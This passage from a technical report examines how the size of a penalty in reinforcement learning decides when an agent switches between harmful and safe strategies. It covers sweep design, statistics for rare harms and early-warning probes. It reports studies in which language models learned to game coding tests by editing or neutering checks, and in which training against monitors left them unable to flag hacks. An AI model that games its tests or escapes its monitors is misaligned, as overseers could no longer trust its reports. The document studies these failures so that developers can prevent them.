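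Rewarding one word also changed how often the model used others. When the hidden word was "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" was 20 percentage points higher, although the reward did not depend on that word. The model seems to have moved from fairy tales to adventure stories, where both words fit. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and note that it can happen under a correctly specified reward. So a harmful behaviour that adds nothing to the reward can still become more common if it tends to appear in answers that score higher for other reasons.

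### Cheating in the data before reinforcement learning

A behaviour's starting frequency depends on earlier training, and developers can change it by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The puzzle came as a program with a test. The model could solve the puzzle, or edit the program or the test so that the test passed without a solution. The reward depended mainly on whether the test passed, with a small component for formatting.

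Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every example that passed the test, including fewer than 200 cheats (1.2 per cent of the total). After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning some had begun to exploit the test, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters eventually cheated in over 80 per cent of attempts. When the researchers removed the cheats from the examples before fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model, its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout.

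The effect varied a lot between models. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters never learned to cheat despite seeing the same examples, and two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent. In a further test, each model saw 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were cheats. Higher shares led to earlier cheating. One of the two resistant small models reached about 80 per cent with only 100 cheats in its data, fewer than it had seen before. For that model, the concentration of bad examples seems to have mattered more than their number.

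Earlier data also affected which harmful strategy a model came to use. The 7-billion-parameter model almost always overrode the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without such examples changed the puzzle's target.

Khalifa and colleagues then tried penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for cheating, against a reward of 1 for a pass. With a penalty of 0.25, a cheat still earns 0.75, so an exact optimiser would keep cheating on any puzzle it solves honestly less than 75 per cent of the time. Yet even this penalty kept cheating below 20 per cent, and larger ones kept it lower still. One possible reason is that cheating was rare at the start and the penalty left it only a small advantage, so the model had time to improve at honest work first. A penalty that is too small in theory can therefore work in a particular run, but it might fail in a longer run or on harder puzzles.

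### Whether a policy switches back

Suppose a developer trains an agent at w = 0, sees it become harmful, and raises the weight to 1.5. In the earlier example with η = 0.1, the log-odds of harm rise from −4.6 to 15.4 in 200 steps. At the new weight they fall by 0.05 per step, so the agent needs 308 steps to return to even odds and 400 to return to its starting point. An agent trained at 1.5 from the beginning would never have become harmful. For about 300 steps, then, two agents with the same weight behave in opposite ways because of their histories, an effect engineers call hysteresis.

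Real agents could take much longer to recover. At log-odds of 15.4, the agent gives a safe answer about once in 5 million attempts. If it never samples a safe answer, the penalty lowers the reward of every sampled answer equally, so training that compares answers has nothing to reinforce.

A KL penalty can help or hinder efforts to undo a switch to harmful behaviour. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, the best policy depends only on the current weight, so long enough training at a corrected weight should undo the switch. If the developer makes the harmful model the new reference, with odds of 220 at β = 0.1, a larger weight is needed. The weight that gives even odds rises from 0.54 to 1.54, and the weight for 1 in 10,000 rises from 1.46 to 2.46.

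In simulated control tasks, policies do return to earlier behaviour when the reward weights change back. The automatically adjusted weights described earlier rise and fall during training, and the agents' behaviour changes with them, although in one case it lagged by about 8,000 episodes. Those agents usually keep trying varied actions, which allows them to switch back.

There is little evidence from language models. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on coding problems and let them rewrite the tests. For roughly the first 10 steps, the models often tried to cheat but failed, because their rewritten tests contained checks that their own programs couldn't pass. They then tried to solve the problems honestly. After about step 25, they returned to cheating, this time by replacing the checks with statements that always succeed.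 The pattern appeared in all five repeats for both models.

Whether the models returned to cheating depended on how much reward honest work earned. On easier problems, the larger model kept working honestly, while the smaller one went back to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. A developer who stopped training at step 20 would have seen cheating decline and might have thought the problem was solved. The reward function stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a developer restores a reward weight.

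*Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025), a personal research report, states that hacking is easier to prevent than to reverse, but it describes only attempts at prevention. The claim is plausible given the arithmetic above. A proper test would raise the weight after hacking has taken over and keep training until the earlier behaviour either returned or clearly did not.

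### When normalisation changes the weights

Many of these experiments used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. For each prompt it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the answer.

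Suppose one answer in a group of eight is harmful, the other seven are equally good, and the harmful one scores 0.01 higher than the rest after the penalty. Its advantage is 2.65. A lead of 1 would give the same advantage, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the lead. Training then no longer slows near a tie, and the model changes as fast at w = 0.99 as at w = 0. The slowdown returns when the answers' rewards also differ for other reasons. If the task reward varies within the group with a standard deviation of 0.5, a lead of 0.01 adds only about 0.02 to the advantage.

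Dividing by the standard deviation can also change where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards with a diversity bonus, which can let two different answers persist. With groups of four, the division moved the predicted settling point from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01 of the new value. The shift may be smaller for an ordinary harm penalty, because that penalty doesn't depend on the rest of the group.

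A large penalty can also weaken the training signal from the other rewards. *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that GRPO preserves the ratio between the weights, but one large-scale reward can dominate the standard deviation. In its example, one of several rewards supplied 91 per cent of the total variance. With w = 30 and one harmful answer in eight, the standard deviation is about 10. GRPO divides by this figure, so a difference of 1 in task reward between two safe answers shrinks to 0.1. The model therefore learns little from that group except to avoid the harm.

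Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object that when two answers can each earn 0, 1 or 2 points, GRPO gives the better one the same advantage whether the scores are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Their method normalises each reward component separately, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results. In tests on tool use, mathematics and coding, it mostly did better than GRPO.

Separate normalisation also changes the effect of a given weight. In the running example, the harmful strategy earns 3 more than the safe one and causes one more unit of harm. Dividing each component by its own standard deviation makes these two differences the same size, so the strategies tie at w = 1, whereas with GRPO they still tie at w = 3. Under separate normalisation, they would tie at w = 1 even if the harmful strategy earned 300 more than the safe one. A developer who switches between the two methods and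 keeps the same weights therefore changes the point at which the strategies tie without noticing.

Liu and colleagues also tested how closely behaviour follows the nominal weights. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one point for a correct answer and a second reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a competition benchmark by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute the small effect of the earlier reductions to the fact that keeping answers short is much easier to learn than getting them right. A flat stretch is also expected between tipping points. For example, if shortening an answer lowers the chance that it is correct by 0.3, shortening it raises the expected reward at any length weight above 0.3.

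Giving the length reward only to correct answers made the effect of the weight steadier, but the model kept to the limit less often. With GRPO, the share of overlong answers on the same benchmark rose from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent, while accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent.

Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation is not a reliable fix. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* favours leaving it out, but in Liu and colleagues' tool-use task, a small model trained that way never learned the required format, while one trained with ordinary GRPO got the format right 76 per cent of the time.

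### Whether stronger models switch sooner

A more capable agent may earn more from harm, which raises the tipping point. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for this effect in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They built nine flawed rewards, trained networks of very different sizes on each, and measured the true objective separately. For five of the rewards, larger networks did worse on the true objective, and in four of these the change was abrupt.

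In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car permanently on the slip road. This let the other cars drive faster and raised the average speed, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

Only four of the nine flawed rewards had the right components with the wrong weights, and one of these, which penalised lane changes too lightly, produced an abrupt shift. The other five measured the wrong thing, or measured it in too few places. The experiment is therefore better evidence that greater ability can trigger a switch under a fixed reward than that wrong weights usually cause a switch. Ability also depends on more than network size. In the Atari game, longer training on a wrongly weighted reward eventually lowered the true score, although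 the comparison of network sizes showed no such drop.

In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out tests. This seems to point the other way, but the benchmark compares finished coding agents and trains none of them, so it can't show how a policy responds to a reward. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating system. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests check them in combination. Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the weaker ones scored lower on the held-out tests.

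*SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking. Some of it clearly is, as when a 2,900-line "compiler" had memorised the test inputs. But Khalifa and colleagues warn that a program can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones because of ordinary mistakes. Weaker models make more such mistakes, so their larger gaps may partly reflect incompetence. The gap also grew with task size. Among the worst runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

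The two findings are compatible, because greater ability can raise the reward a model gets from both the harmful strategy and honest work. Suppose cheating always earns a reward of 1. A model that solves 35 per cent of its tasks honestly gains an average of 0.65 per task by cheating. A stronger model that solves 90 per cent gains only 0.1, so a much smaller penalty is enough to cancel the gain. A developer who moves to a stronger model therefore has to measure both rewards again on the tasks the new model will face.

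## How to run a sweep and locate the threshold

In large tasks, developers can't calculate the tipping points exactly, and training shifts these points anyway, so developers have to look for them with a sweep. Here is how a sweep might go in the two-strategy example, where the tipping point is 3 but the developer doesn't know it.

1. Fix everything except the weight, including the units of reward and harm, the normalisation, the discount factor, the starting model and the length of training.
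2. Choose a measure of harm that plays no part in training. Decide in advance what harm rate counts as a switch to safe behaviour, for example anything below 0.5.
3. Train at widely spaced weights, each a fixed multiple of the last, such as 0.25, 1, 4, 16 and 64. Include a run at w = 0. If the agent causes no harm there, it hasn't learned the harmful strategy and the sweep can't find a threshold.
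4. Find the neighbouring weights between which harm disappears. Here the agent is harmful at 1 and safe at 4.
5. Bisect that interval by testing the weight in the middle, measured by ratio. The agent is harmful at 2, harmful at 2.83 and safe at 3.36, so the threshold lies between the last two.
6. Repeat the runs in and around the interval with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices.

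The first five steps test nine weights, while an evenly spaced grid with the same precision would need 34. A coarse grid alone leaves wide gaps. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested penalty coefficients of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 20, so a switch between 1 and 5 would leave the threshold uncertain by a factor of five. Its scaling method, which multiplied only the deductions for bad outcomes and left the points for gains unchanged, is still a good one to copy.

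Step 2 matters because training can disable a detector. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested monitors on a fixed set of labelled responses before and after training a model against those monitors. The monitors still flagged nearly all the hacks when their score had been used to lower the reward, but flagged none when the penalty had gone directly into the training loss. A developer who used the disabled monitors to measure harm would have concluded that the penalty had eliminated hacking.

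Bisection also assumes that harm crosses the chosen cut-off only once. This is true for exact optimisers, because a heavier penalty never increases the penalised harm, but it is not guaranteed for trained agents. Even with exact optimisers there may be several tipping points, and bisection finds only the one where harm crosses the cut-off. The partly harmful strategy from earlier is best between w = 2 and w = 4, so a cut-off of 0.75 finds the first tipping point and a cut-off of 0.25 finds the second. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a result similar to the single crossing for a different variable, how strongly a proxy selects answers. As that selection gets stronger, the true reward has at most one turning point.

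Stopping training too early can also put the threshold in the wrong place. Policies change slowly when the harmful and harmless behaviours earn nearly equal reward, so the runs closest to the threshold need the most training. Some runs also stop cheating only temporarily, as Wu and Tang's did.

### Plotting every seed

Suppose ten runs at w = 2.83 have an average harm rate of 0.5. Every run might cause harm in half of its episodes, or five runs might cause harm in every episode and five in none. The average is the same, but in the second case the developer can discard the harmful runs, and a retrained policy has about an even chance of being harmful. The developer therefore needs to plot each run as its own point. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* gives every seed its own panel, with no averaging over time. The panels show that the direct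 penalties worked less reliably across three seeds than the lower rewards did.

There is good evidence that runs split into two groups in this way, although it comes from research on abilities rather than reward weights. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers, with hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many network sizes, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The most common result jumped at a particular size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

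They found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset part of the network, then trained it on news text mixed with exam questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent exam questions, most runs never learned to answer in the required format. With 10 per cent, the runs formed two clusters, and above 20 per cent they all learned the format. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from a single cluster, confirmed the split at 10 per cent. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports, from ten seeds at each of five model sizes, that such abilities also appear suddenly and at random during training.

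The median across seeds is a poor summary for the same reason. If the share of safe runs rises from 45 to 55 per cent, the median jumps from fully harmful to fully safe.

Training several seeds at each weight also makes the bisection more reliable. Suppose that at w = 2, one run in five ends up safe by chance. A developer who trains only one run there has a 20 per cent chance of continuing the search in the wrong half of the interval, and bisection never returns to the other half. Taking the majority result of five runs reduces that chance to about 6 per cent.

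### Estimating the threshold

The share of runs that switch can be treated like the share of patients who respond to a dose. A common dose-response curve is

share switched = 1/(1 + (w₅₀/w)^k)

where w₅₀ is the weight at which half the runs switch and k sets the steepness. Suppose the developer trains ten runs at each of five weights.

| Weight | Runs that switched to safe behaviour | Fitted share |
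|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 3% |
| 2.38 | 2 of 10 | 14% |
| 2.83 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 3.36 | 8 of 10 | 86% |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 97% |

The best fit has w₅₀ = 2.83 and k ≈ 10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for w₅₀ of about 2.6 to 3.1. The developer should report this interval and the raw counts, since reporting only 2.83 would overstate the precision of the estimate.

The weight at which nearly every run is safe is much less certain. The curve reaches 99 per cent safe runs at w = 4.4 and 99.9 per cent at w = 5.5, but these figures depend on the curve's assumed shape because no run tested a weight above 4. Even at w = 4, where all ten runs were safe, the result is compatible with a true rate of harmful runs of up to 26 per cent.

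The result can also depend on what counts as a switch. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* applies 12 pairs of cut-offs, chosen in advance, to each run and takes the most frequent answer as the onset of hacking. A sweep could vary its harm cut-off in the same way.

### What no observed harm means

A handful of episodes is enough to tell a harm rate of 1 from a rate of 0, but showing that harm is rare takes many more. If the harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. For n = 300, this is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. So 300 harmless episodes rule out only harm rates above about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

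In general, the upper limit is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the classic warning that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

| Harmless episodes | Harm rate still possible |
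|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One harmful episode in 300 raises the upper limit on the harm rate to about 1.6 per cent under the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact limits for any count. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the method's lower limit is often zero when harm is rare, so it can't show that a small risk is real without a very large sample.

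Comparing two low harm rates is harder still. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean test should shift the odds between a harm rate of p and a rate of p/2. At p = 1 per cent, 458 clean trials multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by ten. At p = 0.1 per cent, 520 clean trials multiply them by only 1.3. By the same formula, a tenfold shift at p = 0.01 per cent would take about 46,000 clean trials.

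These calculations assume independent trials, and episodes from the same training run are not independent evidence about the training method. Suppose a developer collects 30 harmless episodes from each of ten runs. If the method produces a harmful agent in one run in ten, there is still a 35 per cent chance that all ten agents are safe. The 300 episodes are therefore weak evidence about an eleventh agent, even though they are good evidence about the first ten. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes a similar point about developers' safety reports, some of which count repeated attempts at a single task. It adds that a reported rate of 0 per cent means little without the number of trials.

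A claim about a safety margin should therefore state separately what the sweep shows about the threshold, about retrained agents and about the agent in use. Suppose the developer chooses w = 6, trains ten agents at that weight, finds all of them safe and tests one on 3,000 episodes without seeing harm. The weight is nearly twice the upper end of the interval for w₅₀, and the tested agent's harm rate is below about 0.1 per cent. But up to a quarter of retrained agents could still be harmful, and showing that fewer than 1 per cent are, without relying on the fitted curve, would take about 300 training runs. Few developers can do that many, so they should test the agent they plan to use and test again whenever they retrain.

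### Sweeps over several weights

A grid with nine values for each of two weights has 81 combinations, or 405 runs with five seeds each. Bisecting along a few directions takes fewer runs. With two weights, the boundary between two strategies is a straight line for exact optimisers, so two points are enough to locate the rest of it.

Suppose the harmful strategy earns 3 more than the safe one and causes one unit of one kind of harm and half a unit of another. The switch then happens where

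w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 3

Bisecting along each axis finds the switch at w₁ = 3 and at w₂ = 6. On the line through these points, the switch should come at w₁ = w₂ = 2 when the weights are equal, which a third bisection can check. If the agents switch somewhere else, a third strategy may be involved, or training may be missing the best policy.

The line also gives the margin for lowering both weights together. If both are 2.5, the developer can lower w₁ alone by 30 per cent or w₂ alone by 60 per cent before the harmful strategy wins, but can lower both together by only 20 per cent.

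### One policy for many weights

A developer can also save runs by training a single policy that takes the weights as an input, then changing the input instead of retraining. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores the reward components separately and recalculates the total for many weightings, so the same experience trains all of them. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses selected corner weights, where the best policies tie, for half of the training and random weights for the other half. This seems sensible for a sweep because it concentrates training near the switches. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) combines several policies in a language model and adjusts their weights after training. Raising a weight improved the matching score in all three configurations tested.

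However, such a policy may ignore the weights it is given. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, trained policies on three games and tested each at 30 combinations of three weights. They measured the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. A correlation of 1 means that a higher weight always brings a higher return.

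| Game | Correlations for the three objectives |
|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |
| A team battle game | 0.74, 0.52, 0.06 |
| Snake | 0.96, −0.16, −0.66 |

In Snake, raising the weight on one objective made the agent do worse at it. The field's standard measures didn't show this, and agents that received no weights scored higher on some of them. For a policy that takes the weight as an input, a flat harm curve might only mean that the network has learned to ignore that input.

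A high rank correlation doesn't prove that the switch is in the right place, because a policy that switches at a weight of 10 instead of 3 can have almost the same correlation. It therefore seems best to use a weight-conditioned policy for the coarse grid, then train separate agents around the interval where it switches.

### From small models to large ones

Developers would like to run the sweep on a small model and apply the threshold to a large one. The most encouraging evidence comes from *SimHack*, in which Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The simulator predicted when hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight other training recipes, with an average error of 11.3 per cent in the median onset. Onset varied so much between seeds that using five real runs of the larger model to predict the median of five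 others gave a larger error, 23.5 per cent.

This result is about when a switch happens under a fixed reward, not the weight at which behaviour changes. The simulator also needed sample answers from the large model and the same pool of problems. A model's initial hacking rate was not enough to predict when hacking would begin. Generating more answers per problem during training or putting easy problems first could make hacking start earlier, so these settings also need to stay fixed in a sweep.

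A sweep on a small model can also miss reward hacking entirely. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly hacked its reward, so a sweep on it would have found no threshold to transfer to larger models.

A reasonable compromise is to find the threshold on a small model and multiply it by the ratio of the large model's gain from harm to the small model's. If the small model switches at 2.83 and gains 3 from harm, while the large model gains 5, the first estimate for the large model is 2.83 × 5/3 ≈ 4.7. A few runs on either side of that value would then test it. This assumes that the harm per episode is the same for both models and that the large model has already found its best exploit.

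### Early-warning signals

A sweep takes less compute if the developer can tell early that a run is heading for harmful behaviour. In June 2026, Beigi and colleagues proposed a probe for this. They showed a coding model a fixed set of programs that passed flawed tests but didn't solve the task. For each program, they asked the model whether it was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models scored the answers. The probe's value is the share of programs for which all three answers scored at least 4 out of 5.

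The probe value passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before the model was hacking in at least a quarter of its attempts. It also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate could. Among checkpoints with hack rates below 5 per cent, the hack rate 20 steps later was 5 per cent for those with a low probe value and 37 per cent for those with a high one.

Beigi and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate or a miss rate for these forecasts. Their reported scores of 0.85 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance, measure how well the network's internal activity predicts the judges' ratings rather than how well the probe predicts hacking. They call the 0.35 cut-off descriptive, so it still needs testing on new runs.

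One of their experiments suggests that false alarms could be common. When they replaced the flawed tests with correct ones during training, hacking fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but the probe stayed above 0.7. An alarm set at 0.35 would have kept sounding for a model that had almost stopped hacking. When they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The probe therefore seems to measure how readily a model will hack if the reward allows it, which is useful to know when a run looks safe only because its penalty is high.

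EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to estimate exploit rates too low to observe. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of between 100 and 100,000. One reason is that most early exploits came from innocent-looking reasoning, which the method doesn't sample. The trend in the estimates did better, ranking cases that later developed exploits above those that didn't 90 per cent of the time at the earliest cut-off and every time at the next. But there were only 16 cases, and the comparison was mostly between a model trained on exploits and models trained on other data. The experiment also trained the models to imitate examples instead of using reinforcement learning.

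Chauhan's report uses a warning signal from ecology. Near a sudden transition, a system recovers from disturbances more slowly, so its fluctuations last longer. Chauhan raised a warning when the correlation between successive fluctuations in the hack rate passed 0.7. The warnings came 700 to 2,800 steps ahead. The reported figures are consistent with six detections in eight cases of hacking. With rewards for final answers only, where hacking was worst, the method caught one case in three. There were no false alarms in the 12 cases without hacking, but by the same reasoning as before, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22 per cent.

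Simpler checks may detect reward hacking as well as probes of a model's internal activity do. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small model trained on arithmetic with a planted loophole. A probe detected hacking almost perfectly, but so did reading the answers, because the hack was to copy a number from the question.

Developers also need to measure error rates over whole runs. If a signal gives a false alarm at 1 per cent of checkpoints, the errors are independent, and the developer checks 50 checkpoints per run, about 39 per cent of harmless runs will trigger at least one alarm. None of these signals is yet reliable enough to replace finishing the run and measuring harm.

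### The objection to trial and error

Knox and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat trial-and-error reward design as a warning sign. They argue that the reward defines the problem, so designers shouldn't adjust it to suit one attempted solution. Besides the overfitting risk described earlier, they warn that tuning the reward with one algorithm gives that algorithm an unfair advantage if the designer later compares it with others.

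They accept two exceptions. Designers may tune extra rewards that only help the agent learn, as long as those rewards are kept separate from the true objective. They may also revise the objective if watching the agent changes their understanding of what good performance is.

A sweep resembles the practice they criticise, since it also trains many agents under different rewards and compares the results, but the developer uses those results differently. Someone who only wants the best-looking run stops at the first weight that seems harmless. Suppose the true harm rate is 1 per cent at each of eight weights, and the developer tests each on 299 episodes. Each weight has a 5 per cent chance of showing no harm, but the chance that at least one of the eight shows none is 34 per cent. Choosing that weight and reporting its clean result would be misleading.

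Someone measuring robustness chooses the harm measure, the grid of weights and the cut-off before the sweep, and reports every run. They then pick a weight w well away from the point where behaviour switches, and test it on new seeds and new episodes. The objective stays fixed as w varies, because the harm measure is separate from the training reward and w is only a means of reducing harm.

This answers the objection about changing the problem, but only partly answers the one about overfitting, because a measured threshold is still specific to one algorithm, training length and set of tasks. If the final agent trains for three times as long as the agents in the sweep, the developer needs to repeat at least the runs nearest the threshold at the new length.

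## What published sweeps have found

Most published experiments with penalty weights are side studies in papers about new training methods. They usually cover a handful of weights, and few were designed to find a tipping point. Whether a change looks abrupt or gradual depends heavily on what the researchers measured.

### When any penalty is enough

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, varied a penalty on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for running forwards. One part of its body had to stay at a height between 0.4 and 1. During training, a rule checked each action the agent proposed. If the action looked unsafe, a backup took over, and the agent received the penalty and no further reward in that episode. After training, the researchers removed the backup to test whether the agent had learned to stay safe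 without it.

One study compared a planning rule, which used a model of the robot to look 16 steps ahead, with a simpler rule that predicted only the height after the next action. The agent learned to be safe with any penalty above zero under the planning rule, but needed a "relatively large" penalty under the simpler one.

The main experiments compare the two rules at only one penalty, 0.1, with eight runs for each rule. Once the backup was gone, agents trained with the planning rule were consistently safe, while those trained with the simpler rule consistently broke the height limit, which they had never done in training.

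Wagener and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. If rewards are never negative and every state offers at least one action that doesn't trigger the rule, an agent can always continue with permitted actions and earn at least zero from there on. Triggering the rule earns −w and nothing more, so not triggering it is better for every w above zero, and the tipping point is zero.

A rule that looks only one step ahead can let the agent enter a state where every action triggers the rule. In a toy example from Wagener and colleagues, the agent can earn 1 by entering such a state or 0 by going elsewhere. The penalty w arrives one step later, so entering returns 1 − γw and the tipping point is w = 1/γ, or about 1.01 at γ = 0.99. As with the delayed violations discussed earlier, the tipping point grows exponentially with the delay, reaching about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Wagener and colleagues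 suspect that their simpler rule sometimes left the robot without a permitted action.

The theorem describes optimal agents. For trained agents, the paper proves a bound that falls gradually as the penalty weight w rises, instead of switching at a threshold. If a policy's return is within ε of the best, removing the backup adds at most ε/w to its probability of failure (with later failures discounted). For a policy that falls short by 0.05, the bound is 50 percentage points at w = 0.1, 5 points at w = 1 and half a point at w = 10. A heavier penalty can therefore make an imperfect agent safer even where the tipping point is zero.

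In every version of the sweep, as the penalty increased, agents were safer without the backup but earned less return. Agents under heavier penalties also became safe earlier in training. The sweep shows that the penalty needed depends on the rule that triggers it, but Wagener and colleagues don't estimate the critical value for the simpler rule.

### A drone that relied on its safety filter

A safety filter is a program that checks each action and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight with such a filter on. The drone earned up to 1 point per step, or 250 per flight, for staying close to the path. It lost points in proportion to the squared size of each correction the filter made.

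The study tested four weights on that penalty, with five runs per weight, and each trained drone flew from 100 starting points. The table gives the average return, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Correction penalty | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 (13.8) | 11.2 (15.7) |
| 1 | 214.1 (14.0) | 31.2 (44.8) |
| 10 | 210.7 (14.0) | 210.7 (50.0) |
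| 100 | 202.4 (13.4) | 202.3 (19.1) |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 hardly changes the return when the filter is on, but raises it almost sevenfold when the filter is off. The lightly penalised drones had apparently learned to propose unsafe actions and rely on the filter to correct them. A developer who tested only with the filter on would have seen all four policies perform well.

This is the clearest jump in any of the control experiments, but it may not be a switch between two strategies. The penalty grows with the square of the correction, so a drone can reduce it by relying on the filter a little less, just as the vehicle in the earlier example could reduce harm by driving a little more slowly. A measure of how jerkily the drone flew with the filter on fell steadily as the penalty rose, from 9.4 to 7.5, 3.8 and 3.0. Even a small remaining dependence on the filter can be enough to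 cause a crash, so the return could have jumped even if the policy changed smoothly. The tested weights are a factor of ten apart, which is too far to tell whether it did.

Without the filter, drones trained at every weight broke limits on position, speed or angle, though less often at higher penalties, so a good return does not mean that the drone was harmless. Some of the flights at a penalty of 10 probably failed outright, since their returns had a standard deviation of 50, about what would result if one flight in 20 earned nothing.

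Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained drones without the filter and penalised them by a fixed amount for each step outside the limits. At penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the drones broke the limits in 83, 78, 67 and 75 per cent of their training steps. Training failed to converge at penalties above 1.

The rise at the end is consistent with the proof that a heavier penalty never increases the penalised harm, because the proof concerns optimal policies and these figures cover the whole of training. With five runs per weight, the rise could also be chance. At a penalty of 1 point per violation, a drone can't gain from a step outside the limits, because even following the path perfectly earns at most 1 point per step. But the drone still spent three quarters of its training outside the limits, which suggests that the obstacle was learning rather than the size of the penalty.

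In a further test, policies were trained in a more realistic simulation and then flown on a physical drone. At correction penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10, they broke the limits in 11.9, 6.3 and 2.7 per cent of training steps, and their return in real flights was 314, 316 and 306 out of a possible 375. Here the violation rate appears to fall gradually as the penalty rises, but the trend is uncertain because the spread between runs was about as large as the rates.

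### Penalties of 1 and 1,000

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) used two fixed penalties as baselines for a new method. In one task, a simulated vehicle had to follow a winding path that swung 2.5 metres to either side of a lane's centre, past the lane's edges at 1.8 metres. The reward subtracted weighted squared errors in position, speed and heading. The penalty applied at every step when the vehicle was outside the lane or pointed too far sideways.

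The published reward formula is detailed enough for a rough estimate of the tipping point. Where the path is farthest out, a vehicle that stays at the edge of the lane is 0.7 metres away from it. This costs

50 × (0.7/1.8)² ≈ 7.6

points per step. Crossing the line avoids this cost and incurs the penalty w instead. If position were the only thing that mattered and the vehicle could move sideways instantly, it would cross wherever the cost of staying in the lane exceeded w.

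| Penalty | Estimated share of time outside the lane | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | none |
| 1 | 39% | none |
| 4 | 25% | none |
| 7 | 9% | none |
| above 7.6 | 0 | all |

In this idealised case, the time spent outside the lane falls gradually, while the share of safe episodes jumps from none to all. The same policies would therefore appear to change smoothly or abruptly, depending on which measure researchers plotted.

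Yun and colleagues tested a penalty below this estimate and one about 130 times above it. In their other task, a drone had to fly a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling. They trained ten agents for each setting and ran 1,000 episodes with each.

| Task | Penalty | Safe episodes | Worst violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1 | 1.8% | 8.12 m | 0.53 m |
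| Vehicle | 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 1.11 m |
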